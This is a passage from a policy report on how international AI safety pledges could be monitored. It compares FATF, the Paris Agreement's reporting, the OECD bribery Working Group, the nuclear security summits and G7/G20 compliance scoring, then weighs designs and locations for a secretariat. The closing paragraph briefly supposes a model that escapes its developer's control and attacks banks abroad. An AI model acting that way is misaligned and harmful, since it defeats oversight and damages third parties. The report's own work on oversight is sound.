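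Nobody can yet know whether these reforms work. FATF (2025) reported in October that Belgium and Malaysia were the first countries reviewed in the new round, and their three-year periods run until October 2028. FATF (2026) announced in February that the plenary had adopted reports on Austria, Italy and Singapore.

### The Paris Agreement's reports

The Paris Agreement of 2015 gives reviewers much less to judge. Each state sets its own climate target and has no legal duty to reach it, but is legally required to report every two years on its emissions and progress. The least developed countries and small island states may choose what to submit and when.

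The UN climate secretariat then picks a team of technical experts from governments' nominees to review the report. The experts check whether the report follows the common rules, look at the state's progress towards its target and identify where the state needs help with reporting, but they may not say whether the target is adequate. Afterwards, other states can question the government in an open session, which the agreement calls a "facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress".

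The first biennial transparency reports were due by the end of 2024. By 27 February 2025, 105 parties had filed and 90 had not, according to *Assessing the first Biennial Transparency Reports submitted to the UNFCCC* (Pingault and Martius, 2025). The EU and its member states account for 28 of the 105. All 90 that had not filed were outside Annex I, the list of industrialised countries in the 1992 UN climate convention, and some of them were allowed to file late. The reports covered a larger share of emissions than of parties, representing some 75% of the world's 2020 emissions by mid-April, according to the *2025 Synthesis Report of Biennial Transparency Reports* (UNFCCC, 2025).

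A committee of twelve experts handles compliance with the Paris Agreement. It can open a case on its own initiative when a state fails to submit a target or a required report, but not when a state misses its target. It can discuss the problem with the government, suggest a plan, point to sources of help, and formally record that a report is missing. UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026) reaffirmed that the committee is non-adversarial and non-punitive, and described a new guide to help states with their reporting. States' second reports are due on 31 December 2026.

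This treatment is gentle, yet the United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026. The system has produced a large body of expert-checked information in a common format, but it is much harder to show that the reports have cut any country's emissions. Like the Paris Agreement, the Seoul commitments let each signatory set its own threshold, but they lack the agreement's regular deadline, common format and expert review.

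### The OECD Working Group on Bribery

Governments signed the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention in 1997. It obliges them to make it a crime to bribe foreign officials in order to win business. No court enforces the treaty. The Working Group, in which every party has a seat, reviews its members in phases:

- Phase 1 examined whether each country's laws met the treaty's requirements.
- Phase 2 examined whether the country had the police, prosecutors and procedures to apply them.
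- Phase 3, which began in 2010, concentrated on actual investigations and prosecutions.
- Phase 4, which began in 2016, examines enforcement again, along with the problems that earlier reviews left unresolved in that country.

Two members other than the country under review supply the lead examiners. The OECD secretariat sends out the questions, organises the visit and drafts the report with the examiners, who also hear from lawyers, journalists, companies and campaigners. When the report reaches the full group, the country under review can argue for changes and have its views recorded, but under a rule diplomats call "consensus minus one", it cannot block the report alone.

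In December 2006, Britain's Serious Fraud Office dropped an investigation into arms sales to Saudi Arabia by BAE Systems, Britain's largest defence company, on grounds of national security. The Working Group publicly expressed serious concern within weeks, and later sent examiners back to London for an extra review. Much of Britain's bribery law was about a century old, and the group had been asking for a new law for years. In October 2008 it published a report that called Britain's efforts unsatisfactory and warned that business partners and development banks might start to look more closely at British companies. Parliament passed the Bribery Act in April 2010.

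The group probably deserves some of the credit, since its report gave British reformers an authoritative list of faults and a reason to hurry. But British campaigners, the press and the government's own law reform advisers were also pushing for change, so nobody can say how much difference the report made. The investigation into the Saudi contracts stayed closed. Many other members have never punished a company for bribing a foreign official. In February 2025 President Trump paused enforcement of the American law on foreign bribery, which had been the most actively enforced in the world, and the Working Group had no power to stop him.

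### Which of these AI has

| | FATF | Paris Agreement | Working Group on Bribery | AI commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can make a bad finding costly | Banks and investors, though the evidence is disputed | Mainly voters and campaigners | Campaigners, and sometimes business partners | Customers, staff and investors, if they hear of it |
| How often a review comes round | Every six years, with follow-up between | Every two years | In repeated phases since 1999 | No official review; the OECD invites yearly self-reports |
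| Who drafts the findings | Assessors from other countries, with the secretariat | Expert teams, with the secretariat | Examiners from two members, with the secretariat | No official body |
| Can the signatory stop a critical finding? | Not alone | Experts cannot judge the target itself | Not alone | The company writes its own report |

Market pressure would be the hardest of these to reproduce. Banks used FATF's list because regulators were already fining them for taking on the wrong customers, but no regulator fines a hospital for buying software from a company that broke its Seoul promises. Insurers or large corporate customers might eventually want such a list, but a monitoring body could not count on that demand at the start.

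Repeated rounds also let reviewers examine laws first and results later, as the Working Group did, and the next team will check any apology or promise of reform. The OECD questionnaire is an early form of this for AI, and at least fifteen organisations have answered it twice. But nobody at the OECD compares the two sets of answers to see whether a company did what it said it would.

No official body drafts findings on whether governments keep their AI commitments. This is the easiest gap to fill because it requires neither a treaty nor the help of banks. The order of work matters as much as the drafting. At FATF and the Working Group, outsiders write the text, the country under review gets a fair chance to correct it, and a single government that objects can't block its publication.

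Peer review itself would be harder to apply to AI. FATF assesses how well governments supervise their banks, and it can draw assessors from dozens of members that have banks of their own. Only a few countries have companies building frontier models, and the two that matter most, the United States and China, would be wary of letting each other's officials in. Companies could review one another instead, but each would have to show a competitor how it tests and protects its most valuable product.

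## What happens to summit pledges when there is no permanent secretariat?

Governments can keep summit pledges fairly well without a permanent secretariat, as long as the summits continue. The Nuclear Security Summits ended in 2016, and within a decade most of the follow-up had stopped. The G7 and the G20, a larger group of rich and developing economies, still meet every year under a new host. Volunteers coordinated at the University of Toronto produce the fullest record of whether members keep their promises.

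### Four summits on nuclear material

In April 2009 President Barack Obama called for a worldwide effort to secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. Leaders met in Washington a year later, then in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016. Fifty-three countries took part, mainly to keep terrorists from obtaining highly enriched uranium or plutonium, either of which can fuel a nuclear bomb.

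Each summit produced a joint text that every participant had to accept, so the texts were cautious. Countries made more specific promises separately. A "house gift" was one country's pledge to do something definite, such as giving up its enriched uranium. From 2012, groups of countries also made joint pledges called "gift baskets". Any participant could propose one and needed only a few others to sign it. The number of signatories ranged from three to 35.

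Countries rejected a proposed template for progress reports before the 2012 Nuclear Security Summit because they disliked reporting on promises with no legal force. But more than 90% of them published reports in 2012 and again in 2014, according to Cann, Davenport and Parker in *The Nuclear Security Summit* (2016). Only Egypt filed nothing in either year. The reports varied in quality, but many were longer and more precise the second time.

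Governments had a worse reporting record under a nuclear security treaty than at the nuclear security summits. The treaty legally obliges them to tell the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has a permanent staff in Vienna, what laws they have passed to apply it. Only a small share did so, according to retired ambassador Kees Nederlof's chapter in Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly's *The Nuclear Security Summits* (2018). The comparison is rough because the treaty has about three times as many members as the summits had. Still, the prospect of facing other leaders seems to have prompted more reporting than the treaty's legal duty did.

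### How many pledges did countries keep?

Countries made 60 national pledges in 2010. About 60% were complete after one year, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and more than 90% by the 2012 summit, according to Cann and colleagues. Some of that increase would have come with time anyway, but Cann and colleagues also think countries hurried to finish before their leaders met again.

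The totals for the whole series are much less certain. The White House's *The Nuclear Security Summits* (2016) gives more than 260 national commitments from the first three summits, over three-quarters of them implemented, and nearly 90 new ones in 2016, for a total of about 350. Kutchesfahani and colleagues counted more than 935 over the same four summits, an average of 18 per country, using progress reports as well as leaders' statements. Without an official list of pledges, it is hard to know what total to use when calculating a completion rate. The outside counts also relied heavily on governments' own accounts of what they had done.

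Some results are easier to confirm. The number of countries holding material that could be used in a nuclear weapon fell from 32 in 2010 to 24 by the end of 2015. Ukraine promised in 2010 to give up all its highly enriched uranium and finished doing so in 2012, two years before Russia seized Crimea.

Governments might have done some of this without the summits. They could present recently completed work as a house gift, and several of the uranium and plutonium removals had been goals for years. Cann and colleagues say that the summits accelerated these removals, not that the summits caused them. In Ukraine's case, though, acting a few years earlier made a large difference.

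### After the last summit

At the 2016 Nuclear Security Summit, leaders divided the work among five existing bodies, with an action plan for each. These were the UN, the IAEA, Interpol and two voluntary groups, the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism and the Global Partnership against weapons of mass destruction. The officials who had prepared the summits would keep meeting as the Nuclear Security Contact Group to coordinate work on the remaining pledges. More than 30 countries took part in the group at first, according to ExchangeMonitor's *International Conferences to Offer Forum for Nuclear Security Summit Progress Reviews* (2016). In *Descending From the Summit*, Tobey (2016) expected the voluntary pledges, the progress reports and the contact group to last.

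The United States tried to move the practice of bringing pledges from the nuclear security summits to a meeting of ministers at the IAEA in December 2016, but largely failed despite months of diplomacy. Laura Holgate, who had led American preparations for the summits, wrote in 2018 that working-level officials "often seem to have forgotten about the pledges their leaders made". The contact group still had future chairs planned at that time, with Hungary and Argentina due to follow Canada and Jordan.

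By June 2025 the contact group was "moribund", according to Holgate's *Sustaining Attention on the Security of Nuclear Materials and Facilities* (2025). The Global Initiative had suspended its work because the United States and Russia could no longer lead it together. Countries had turned eleven of the joint pledges into IAEA documents that any state could join, but most of these were dormant. Only one, on insider threats, had gained new signatories in five years. One former summit host had said outright that it was no longer focused on nuclear security.

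Reporting also declined. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, found in its 2023 index that only 24 of 47 countries with significant nuclear facilities had published anything about their progress in the previous two years. The index covers a different set of countries from those that attended the summits, so this figure can't be compared directly with the earlier 90%. But the Initiative also found that reporting had worsened in 16 countries and improved in five.

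Pledges lasted best when a country only had to carry them out once. After uranium had been removed from Ukraine, for example, keeping it out did not depend on a contact group continuing to meet. Pledges that called for continuing effort, such as regular reviews and reports, faded much faster. Most AI pledges call for continuing effort, since a company has to test every new model and can rewrite its safety framework at any time.

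It is less clear how much a secretariat would have helped. Its staff could have kept one list of pledges and asked for late reports, which is roughly what the contact group failed to sustain. They could not have repaired relations between the United States and Russia or reversed cuts to national budgets. The IAEA has permanent staff, yet it carried out only three advisory missions on physical security in 2024, compared with five or six a year before the pandemic, and some members blocked agreed conclusions at its 2024 conference on nuclear security. But the IAEA conference did give countries a place to make two new joint pledges eight years after the summits ended.

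### How Toronto scores the G7 and G20

The G7 Research Group has published a yearly report on compliance since 1996, and a sister group has covered the G20 since 2008. Both use the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026). Analysts first list every commitment in the summit's documents, counting only those that are specific enough to measure and that commit members to future action. They then choose a few that best represent the summit and check public sources for what each member did about them before the next summit.

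Each member gets +1 for full or nearly full compliance, 0 for work in progress or an attempt blocked by something outside the government's control, and −1 for failure. The analysts convert an average to a percentage by adding 1, dividing by 2 and multiplying by 100. For example, the G7 promised in 2025 to explore all options for maximising pressure on Russia. Six members scored +1, Japan scored 0 and the United States scored −1. The average is 5 ÷ 8, or 0.625, which becomes 81%.

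This percentage is easy to misread, because a member that has only begun work gets 50%. The latest G7 report, van Nieuwstadt and Goheen's *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (2026), gives an average of 80% for 20 of the 148 commitments that leaders made in Canada in June 2025. With eight members, counting the European Union, that makes 160 separate scores:

| Score | Number of scores | Share |
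|---|---|---|
| +1, full compliance | 106 | 66% |
| 0, work in progress | 45 | 28% |
| −1, failure | 9 | 6% |

G7 members fully kept about two-thirds of the promises assessed. The European Union had the highest score, at 95%, and Japan the lowest, at 65%. The average score was well below the 92% and 96% of the previous two years, but close to the long-run average of 78%.

The G20 does somewhat worse. Its members averaged 70% on 13 commitments from the 2024 summit in Brazil, according to the G20 Research Group's *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report*. The United States scored 27%, a historic low, over a period when President Trump was in office most of the time. The average across all G20 summits from 2008 to 2024 is 71%, as Kirton reports in *G20@20 Review’s Recommendations and G20 Compliance* (2026). That average is based on 447 assessments, although leaders made 3,656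 commitments. The analysts choose commitments for their importance and variety, not at random, so compliance with the rest may be quite different.

The sample includes especially few AI commitments. *G7 AI Governance* (Kirton 2025) reports average compliance of 92% with the G7's AI commitments and concludes that governments do at home what their leaders promise together. But the average covers only four of the 32 AI commitments that leaders made from 2018 to 2023. One of the four was to "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI", which would be hard to break, and another was about retraining workers. The two AI commitments assessed from 2025 concern small businesses and energy supply. These scores provide almost no evidence about whether governments keep promises on the safety of frontier models.

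### Which pledges do governments keep?

The Toronto researchers also look for "compliance catalysts", features of a commitment that might make governments more likely to keep it. They have identified more than twenty, including deadlines, numerical targets and references to an international organisation. They record which features each commitment has and compare them with the scores. Several features recur in the results Kirton lists for twelve G20 subjects.

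| Feature | Subjects on which it goes with higher compliance |
|---|---|
| More commitments on the subject | Energy, health, infrastructure, gender equality, reform of international financial institutions |
| Meetings or agreements of the relevant ministers | Labour, climate, environment, infrastructure |
| Strongly binding language | Macroeconomic policy, energy, gender equality |
| A promise to review progress or follow up | Macroeconomic policy, labour, gender equality |
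| A deadline | Climate, reform of international financial institutions |

The link between ministerial meetings and compliance gives only weak support for having officials keep working on AI commitments between summits. Some subjects have few assessments (infrastructure has nine), and if twenty irrelevant features are tested at the usual statistical threshold, about one can be expected to look important by chance. On development, compliance was higher when there were fewer commitments, the reverse of the pattern on other subjects.

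Governments also choose the wording of their pledges. In the Toronto scheme, strongly binding language commits a member to do more than before, while weak language commits it only to continue existing efforts. Leaders may use strong language, as they may sign treaties, mainly when they already intend to act, so firmer wording in other pledges might achieve very little.

The value of a permanent organisation is also in doubt. The Kirton study pairs six subjects with a specific international body, such as trade with the World Trade Organization (WTO). Compliance on these subjects averaged 74%, against 71% overall. About half of this small gap comes from macroeconomic policy, which scores 81%. Trade scores only 67%, although the WTO has a large staff and a formal system for settling disputes.

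### When governments assess themselves

The G7 also has an official system, the Accountability Working Group, which its members set up in 2009, when they met with Russia as the G8. The group is made up of the members' own officials and publishes a comprehensive report about every three years, with shorter ones on single subjects in between. It concentrates on development, including aid, health and food security, so it has little to do with promises about frontier AI.

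Officials know things that outsiders can't easily find out, such as how much of a budget a ministry has spent, but they are also tactful about one another. In 2011 G8 leaders declared that their total aid had risen from $82.55 billion to $89.25 billion in a year, "while all commitments have not been met in full". They promised to "strive to maintain our efforts". Readers could tell that somebody had fallen short, but not who or by how much.

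The Toronto manual uses this promise as an example. Total aid had grown by 8.1%, so analysts take "maintain our efforts" to mean that each member must increase its own aid by another 8.1%. This makes it clear when a country has fallen short, but it is a demanding reading of a vague phrase. A government could fairly object that it had promised only to keep spending at the same level. Outside scorers are freer to name a country that falls short, but when the wording is loose they partly have to decide for themselves what was promised.

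### Is it better to stay informal?

Supporters of informal summits value leaders' attention most. The White House credited the nuclear summits' success partly to leaders' personal involvement and to regular events where they had to announce something. The high rate of reporting supports this. Velasco and colleagues similarly argue that regular AI summits have kept governments and companies responsive without a formal structure. But leaders' attention is hard to keep. Holgate blamed "summit fatigue" for the decision to stop in 2016, and no one had found another way to make officials hurry.

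Informal groups can also move quickly. The first nuclear summit took place a year after Obama proposed it, and two years later countries had completed most of their first pledges. By contrast, an amendment that extended the nuclear protection treaty to material inside a country took from 2005 to 2016 to come into force. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Security Summits* describes the gift baskets as part of a wider move from standing institutions that seek consensus towards groups that countries can opt into. This is a good argument against requiring everyone to agree before anyone acts, but a weaker one against having a secretariat, since the IAEA now administers joint pledges that countries can join or ignore.

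A host that feels responsible for a summit may work harder on it. As host in 2018, Canada persuaded the G7 to make its first 24 commitments on AI. But it is doubtful that hosting makes a country keep more of its promises. Italy scored 93% on the commitments from its own summit in 2024, according to the G7 Research Group, and 78% on those from Canada's. Canada's score fell from 95% the year before it hosted to 93% as host, although the group's average fell further, by twelve points.

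Host ownership is also why agendas shift. After those 24 commitments in 2018, G7 leaders made two on AI over the next four years. When they returned to the subject in earnest, their emphasis had moved away from risks. Kirton counts 21 of the 24 commitments from 2018 as dealing with risks, but only eight of the 47 in the leaders' 2025 AI statement. In most of those years, a government would have had no occasion to report whether it had kept its 2018 promises or to explain why it had not.

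The G20 has fared worse. The United States took over its presidency for 2026 after staying away from the 2025 summit in Johannesburg, and excluded subjects that earlier hosts had worked on, including the environment and climate. T20 South Africa's *G20*, from a network of think tanks that advises the group, raised the prospect of a "lost year". President Trump also announced that South Africa, the outgoing host, would not be invited to the next summit in Miami, according to allAfrica's *On Paper, It Was Africa's G20*. A troika of hosts would struggle when one member had shut out another. Permanent staff could at least have kept the files and continued to collect reports, if the host let them.

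In 2024, G20 leaders asked for a review of their first full cycle of presidencies, and South Africa's G20 Presidency published the *G20@20 Review Report* (2025) after the Johannesburg summit. By Kirton's summary, it recommends that the G20 remain informal and led by its leaders. It also names insufficient continuity between presidencies as one reason the group has become less effective. Leaders did little about this at Johannesburg. They made 195 commitments, but the G20 Research Group found that very few included any duty to monitor or report on what governments did next.

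## What kind of secretariat should follow up AI commitments, and where should it sit?

The most practical secretariat would be a small permanent staff, probably at the OECD, working for the governments that want one. It would almost certainly start without China and probably without the US government, though it could still follow up on American companies' promises. Most of the more ambitious proposals need the support of at least one of those governments, and neither has offered it.

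### Three forms of secretariat

In January 2025, Velasco and colleagues compared three ways of staffing the AI summits in a memo for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford.

| Form | Who does the work | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light coordination | The host's officials, perhaps with a small working group or a troika | Low cost; freedom to change priorities | Lost records; uneven quality; harder with many members |
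| Hybrid | A small core team that stays for several summits, plus people the host appoints | Some institutional memory; room to grow | Needs steady funding; may react more slowly than a host alone |
| Formal secretariat | A permanent office with its own staff, money and decision-making | The strongest continuity and expertise; a central authority to track commitments | Long negotiations; high cost; possible influence by whoever houses it |

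They chose the hybrid mainly for political reasons. They think keeping governments committed is the summits' hardest problem and matters more than any particular design. A host that can shape the agenda and the guest list has a reason to involve its head of government, whose attention helps negotiators win promises from other governments. A formal secretariat would take away some of the host's control, but a host working alone may leave little behind for the next one. In a hybrid, a small team maintains the files while the host retains its stake in the event, and governments can enlarge the team later if needed.

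The memo draws on comparisons with other international bodies and a workshop with organisers of past summits, so it can't show that hybrids work better. It is better evidence of what people with quite different interests might accept, because its thirty authors include two Google DeepMind employees and several scholars at Chinese institutions, though they do not all endorse every recommendation.

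The hybrid is weak at monitoring because the host keeps final authority over what its summit produces. When the Seoul safety frameworks fell due in February 2025, the host was France, and the French company Mistral AI had not published one. Staff in a hybrid secretariat would have known this, but French officials could have kept it out of the summit's results. The permanent staff would therefore need the right to publish their findings on a fixed date, whoever was hosting. That would move the hybrid some way towards a formal secretariat. The 2027 Geneva summit would be a fairly easy place to start, since none of the twenty companies that signed at Seoul is Swiss.

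Permanent staff could also work faster than the summit calendar allows. Velasco and colleagues recommend a yearly summit with a technical meeting in between, partly to check progress on earlier commitments. After the Paris summit, one co-author, Henry de Zoete, who had advised the British prime minister on AI, argued in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AIGI Spring Newsletter* for summits every six months instead, because companies were now releasing new models every quarter. Leaders would probably resist meeting that often, but a secretariat could question a company about each new model without waiting for a summit.

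### Eighteen months later

The memo called on governments to name the next three hosts and start setting up a secretariat within six months. By July 2026 governments had named hosts but still had no lasting secretariat, so Velasco and colleagues renewed their case for one. They also worried that as the summits grew, wider public engagement would displace sustained work on frontier AI, so they wanted a separate track for it.

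The growth in signatories does strengthen their case. More than three times as many countries signed the New Delhi declaration as the Bletchley one, and it is hard to see how a new team of officials each year could keep track of them all. But governments had done the part that brings prestige without spending the money or giving up the control that the rest requires. If the main obstacle is political will, as the memo argued, redesigning the whole summit series is unlikely to overcome it. A smaller group of governments that already want a secretariat could set one up without waiting for the others.

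### A secretariat that questions companies

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who also co-wrote the Oxford memo, proposed a permanent summit secretariat in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). Its staff would contact companies between summits to make sure they were keeping their Seoul commitments. The organising government would still lead it.

The secretariat's staff would first check whether companies had published the documents they promised. They would then compare those documents with one another, with national rules and with the findings of independent testers. If a company's framework requires a certain level of cybersecurity once a model reaches a given capability, the staff would also check whether that security was in place when the model reached it. Checking for publication requires only a website and a list, as METR has shown, but checking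 cybersecurity requires evidence from inside the company.

In Belfield's plan, the secretariat is an early step towards an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It would set safety standards, monitor companies and countries, and help more countries benefit from frontier AI. It could eventually use cryptography to check remotely whether AI chips were doing undeclared work, without learning what they were computing. Inspections of data centres would come last. The IAEA was founded in 1957 but did not approve its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s.

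Belfield argues that governments could monitor AI development because training a frontier model takes huge, visible data centres full of scarce chips, which only a few companies make. This is a reply to critics of the comparison with nuclear power, who say that software is much harder to inspect than uranium. Governments could also deny the best chips to countries that refused monitoring. Belfield concedes that the case would be much weaker if developers found ways to train models with less computing power or across many sites.

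Two of Belfield's expectations have not held up well. He thought monitoring would be a light burden because a new generation of models would arrive only every one or two years, but de Zoete later described quarterly releases. He also expected the agency to include the United States and its allies but not China, because of general rivalry, Chinese anger at American limits on chip exports, and Western fears of espionage. These are still good reasons to doubt that China would join. But the United States has since declined to sign the 2025 summit statement and the 2026 Paris Declaration, so its allies may have to begin without it.

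### Two calls for a larger institution

The President of the Republic of Finland's Call for Control, in September 2026, described an institution that would convene governments when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, as well as follow up on promises. To do that, its staff would need the developer or a testing institute to send them test results within days. The leaders who signed the call asked for this kind of information too, through mandatory testing before release, with enough access for qualified evaluators, and shared reporting of serious incidents.

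The leaders came from every inhabited continent except South America and included those of Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. However, their twenty countries are home to only three of the twenty companies that signed at Seoul. Fourteen of those companies are American or Chinese, and neither government signed the leaders' text. Britain, France, India, Japan and South Korea didn't sign either, though the text is still open to them. The leaders asked UN members only to "explore" creating an institution and to build on existing mechanisms, so the result could be a new treaty body or extra staff at an existing one.

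Two months later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a more urgent request. At a special summit on AI safety held by the UN and Barbados in Bridgetown on 23 November, he asked governments to begin talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), the framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency, independent oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that could not do all this alone. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he wanted governments to develop it within a year.

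A year is very short for UN negotiations, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor would have to take up the idea. Governments could discuss it in 2027, when they hold the second Global Dialogue and review the Global Digital Compact. They could agree on a general framework by then, but probably not on who would carry out the oversight or whom the overseers could inspect.

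*We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), written with Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, sets out a more modest plan for the UN. The UN would draw up a common safety baseline from existing texts, including the Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments, and give its scientific panel a formal way to feed evidence into the negotiations. Neither step would check anyone's conduct, but the baseline would help a monitor outside the UN by letting it ask companies from different countries the same questions. Governments could support the baseline without accepting inspections.

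### What the United States will accept

The American government currently prefers companies to check themselves. In September 2026, six AI companies made voluntary commitments at the White House, which President Trump also signed. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, identifies them as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Each company promised robust internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether those controls work, and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports.

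Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion". The accord's text allows for its steps to be made law later.

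The external audits could help an international monitor, because an auditor sees evidence that the public doesn't. All six companies also signed at Seoul, so a secretariat could ask each of them who its auditor is, what the auditor examined and whether it will publish the conclusions. A company could refuse, but answering would take little work if its board already has an auditor's report.

Trump's statements in November were mixed. Early in the month, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". A president with these views might let American companies answer a voluntary questionnaire, as several already do for the OECD, but he would be very unlikely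 to let foreign officials order a company to open its laboratories or hold back a model.

### What China will accept

China's leaders sound more cautious about AI. At the September summit in Washington, President Xi Jinping said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). But this caution has not led China to support outside checks. Chinese officials have promised members of their new organisation in Shanghai that it will not bring "unnecessary constraints", and no Chinese company has reported to the OECD.

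China has gained influence as the United States has stepped back. ChinaTechNews' *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* (2026), a magazine feature from Shanghai, describes foreign leaders, prize-winning scientists and security scholars gathering there in July to discuss how to make AI safer. The president of Kazakhstan attended and, two months later, signed the Call for Control. Some governments evidently see no need to choose between Chinese and Western initiatives, so it is more plausible that separate bodies could work together.

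China and the United States have also begun to talk directly. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. In September they scheduled the next round for November and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Both governments described the agreement in almost the same words, except that the White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

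An earlier meeting suggests why such talks may progress slowly. In Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that China seemed to value the talks largely as a way to steady relations, whereas the United States treated them mainly as a way to manage risks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that both countries need agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise follow-up, because without them leaders' support produces "a channel rather than a process".

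The dialogue gives a monitor very little to check, because the two governments have agreed to exchange views but have not listed any promises about how they or their companies will behave. After meeting Xi again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. If the governments write down any guardrails, each will probably want to monitor the other directly before it trusts an international office to do so.

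### Five places to put the staff

| Seat | What it already has | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Permanent staff, a questionnaire and contacts at companies | A member, and several of its companies report | Not a member |
| UN | A scientific panel, a yearly dialogue and almost every country | A member, but opposed to robust regulation | A member, but has not offered to accept checks |
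| A national AI institute | Skilled testers and access to some models | Has an institute in the international network | Outside the network's founding group |
| A neutral host state | A meeting place that both might accept | Could attend without accepting oversight | Could attend without accepting oversight |
| A new organisation | Nothing yet | Unlikely to join soon | Already has its own in Shanghai |

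The OECD could start soonest, because it already collects reports from companies and knows whom to ask about missing ones. Velasco and colleagues warn that some countries may distrust a secretariat housed in an organisation they don't belong to, citing China and the OECD as an example. But a body housed at the OECD can include countries that aren't OECD members. The Financial Action Task Force, which has its secretariat at the OECD's headquarters in Paris, includes China. Governments could set up an AI group in the same way, with its own steering committee and rules on what the staff may publish. The US government might be a bigger obstacle than China's absence, since OECD members normally decide by consensus and the US could object to the OECD housing such a group.

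The UN has a better claim to speak for everyone. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at its first AI dialogue had never before taken part in a discussion of the subject. That makes the UN a good place to agree general standards and help poorer countries test AI systems in their own languages. It is a weaker choice for following up the Seoul or Paris promises, because most of its members did not make them and some would resist setting a precedent for being checked themselves. Guterres also admitted that institutions created after the Second World War, including the UN, were not adequately equipped to deal with power moving from states to companies.

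Britain's AI Security Institute, which coordinates the international network of testing institutes, has much of the technical skill that the OECD and the UN lack. But it tests models with the agreement of their developers, who might cooperate less if it also published findings that they had broken promises. Other governments could also suspect it of going easy on British companies or serving British policy. Velasco and colleagues add that China might feel excluded if the summits relied heavily on the network. The institute would be more useful supplying evidence to a secretariat than acting as one.

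Putting the secretariat in a neutral country might ease some of these suspicions. Velasco and colleagues favour neutral venues for the summits so that the major AI powers will attend, and Switzerland is about to host one. Geneva would be a sensible place for an office if governments could not agree on Paris. But they would still have to decide who belonged, who paid and whether the staff could criticise a signatory, and they have found those questions much harder.

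A new organisation could have rules written for this job, but it would probably take years to set up, as the slow ratification of the Council of Europe's AI convention suggests. Governments might also use the G20, which includes both the United States and China. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that Britain wants to bring international AI standards to the G20 in 2027. The G20 has no permanent staff to monitor commitments, but its leaders could endorse a common set of questions for a secretariat elsewhere to ask.

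### The likeliest arrangement

A coalition that includes neither the US nor the Chinese government is the most likely result over the next few years. The Paris signatories already need people to run their shared repository and receive incident reports, and more signatories are joining. Two weeks after the Paris meeting, President Macron told the Bridgetown summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed, compared with nine of each on the early Dutch list. Some of those governments had also asked for an international institution in September, so they would be the obvious ones to start it.

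| Arrangement | Likelihood in the next few years | What it could monitor | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coalition without both powers | Most likely | Published frameworks, promised test results and members' own pledges | Evidence that companies refuse to share; most Chinese developers |
| Two linked bodies: the coalition's secretariat and the US–China channel | Possible later | The same, plus incidents that either power chooses to report | Incidents that both prefer to keep quiet |
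| One body including both powers | Unlikely | The same promises by companies in every major AI country | Anything that either power could keep off the agenda |

The coalition could monitor American companies because the companies made the promises themselves. A secretariat would not need the US government's permission to read their frameworks, keep old versions or write to them with questions. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI also signed the Paris Declaration, so the secretariat could ask them what they had put in the repository and whether they had a way to shut down a model. Google, Meta and xAI did not sign in Paris, so it could question them only about their Seoul commitments and other promises. If any of these companies declined to answer, the secretariat could publish that fact.

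The secretariat could also monitor its member governments, for example by asking whether each had opened the whistleblower channel it promised in Paris or had passed on incident reports that other members needed. Companies would then find it harder to complain that governments were checking everyone but themselves.

China would be the largest gap. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed at Seoul, so the secretariat could ask why they had not published frameworks, although Chinese companies have mostly ignored such requests. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign, so they have no Seoul promises to keep. Belfield warns that democratic countries should not be held back by following rules that others ignore. This objection is weak against asking companies for documents, which take little effort to publish, but much stronger against a promise to pause development, because a Chinese rival could use the pause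 to catch up.

That is the main reason to link the coalition to the US–China channel, even if neither power joins. The Paris signatories have promised to share information on serious incidents, and the two powers have agreed to tell each other about some. A named contact on each side could pass on urgent warnings, such as a model that had escaped its developer's control and was attacking banks abroad. The governments would first have to agree what counts as an incident and who may see the details. They would still be conceding much less than if they opened their companies to a common inspector.

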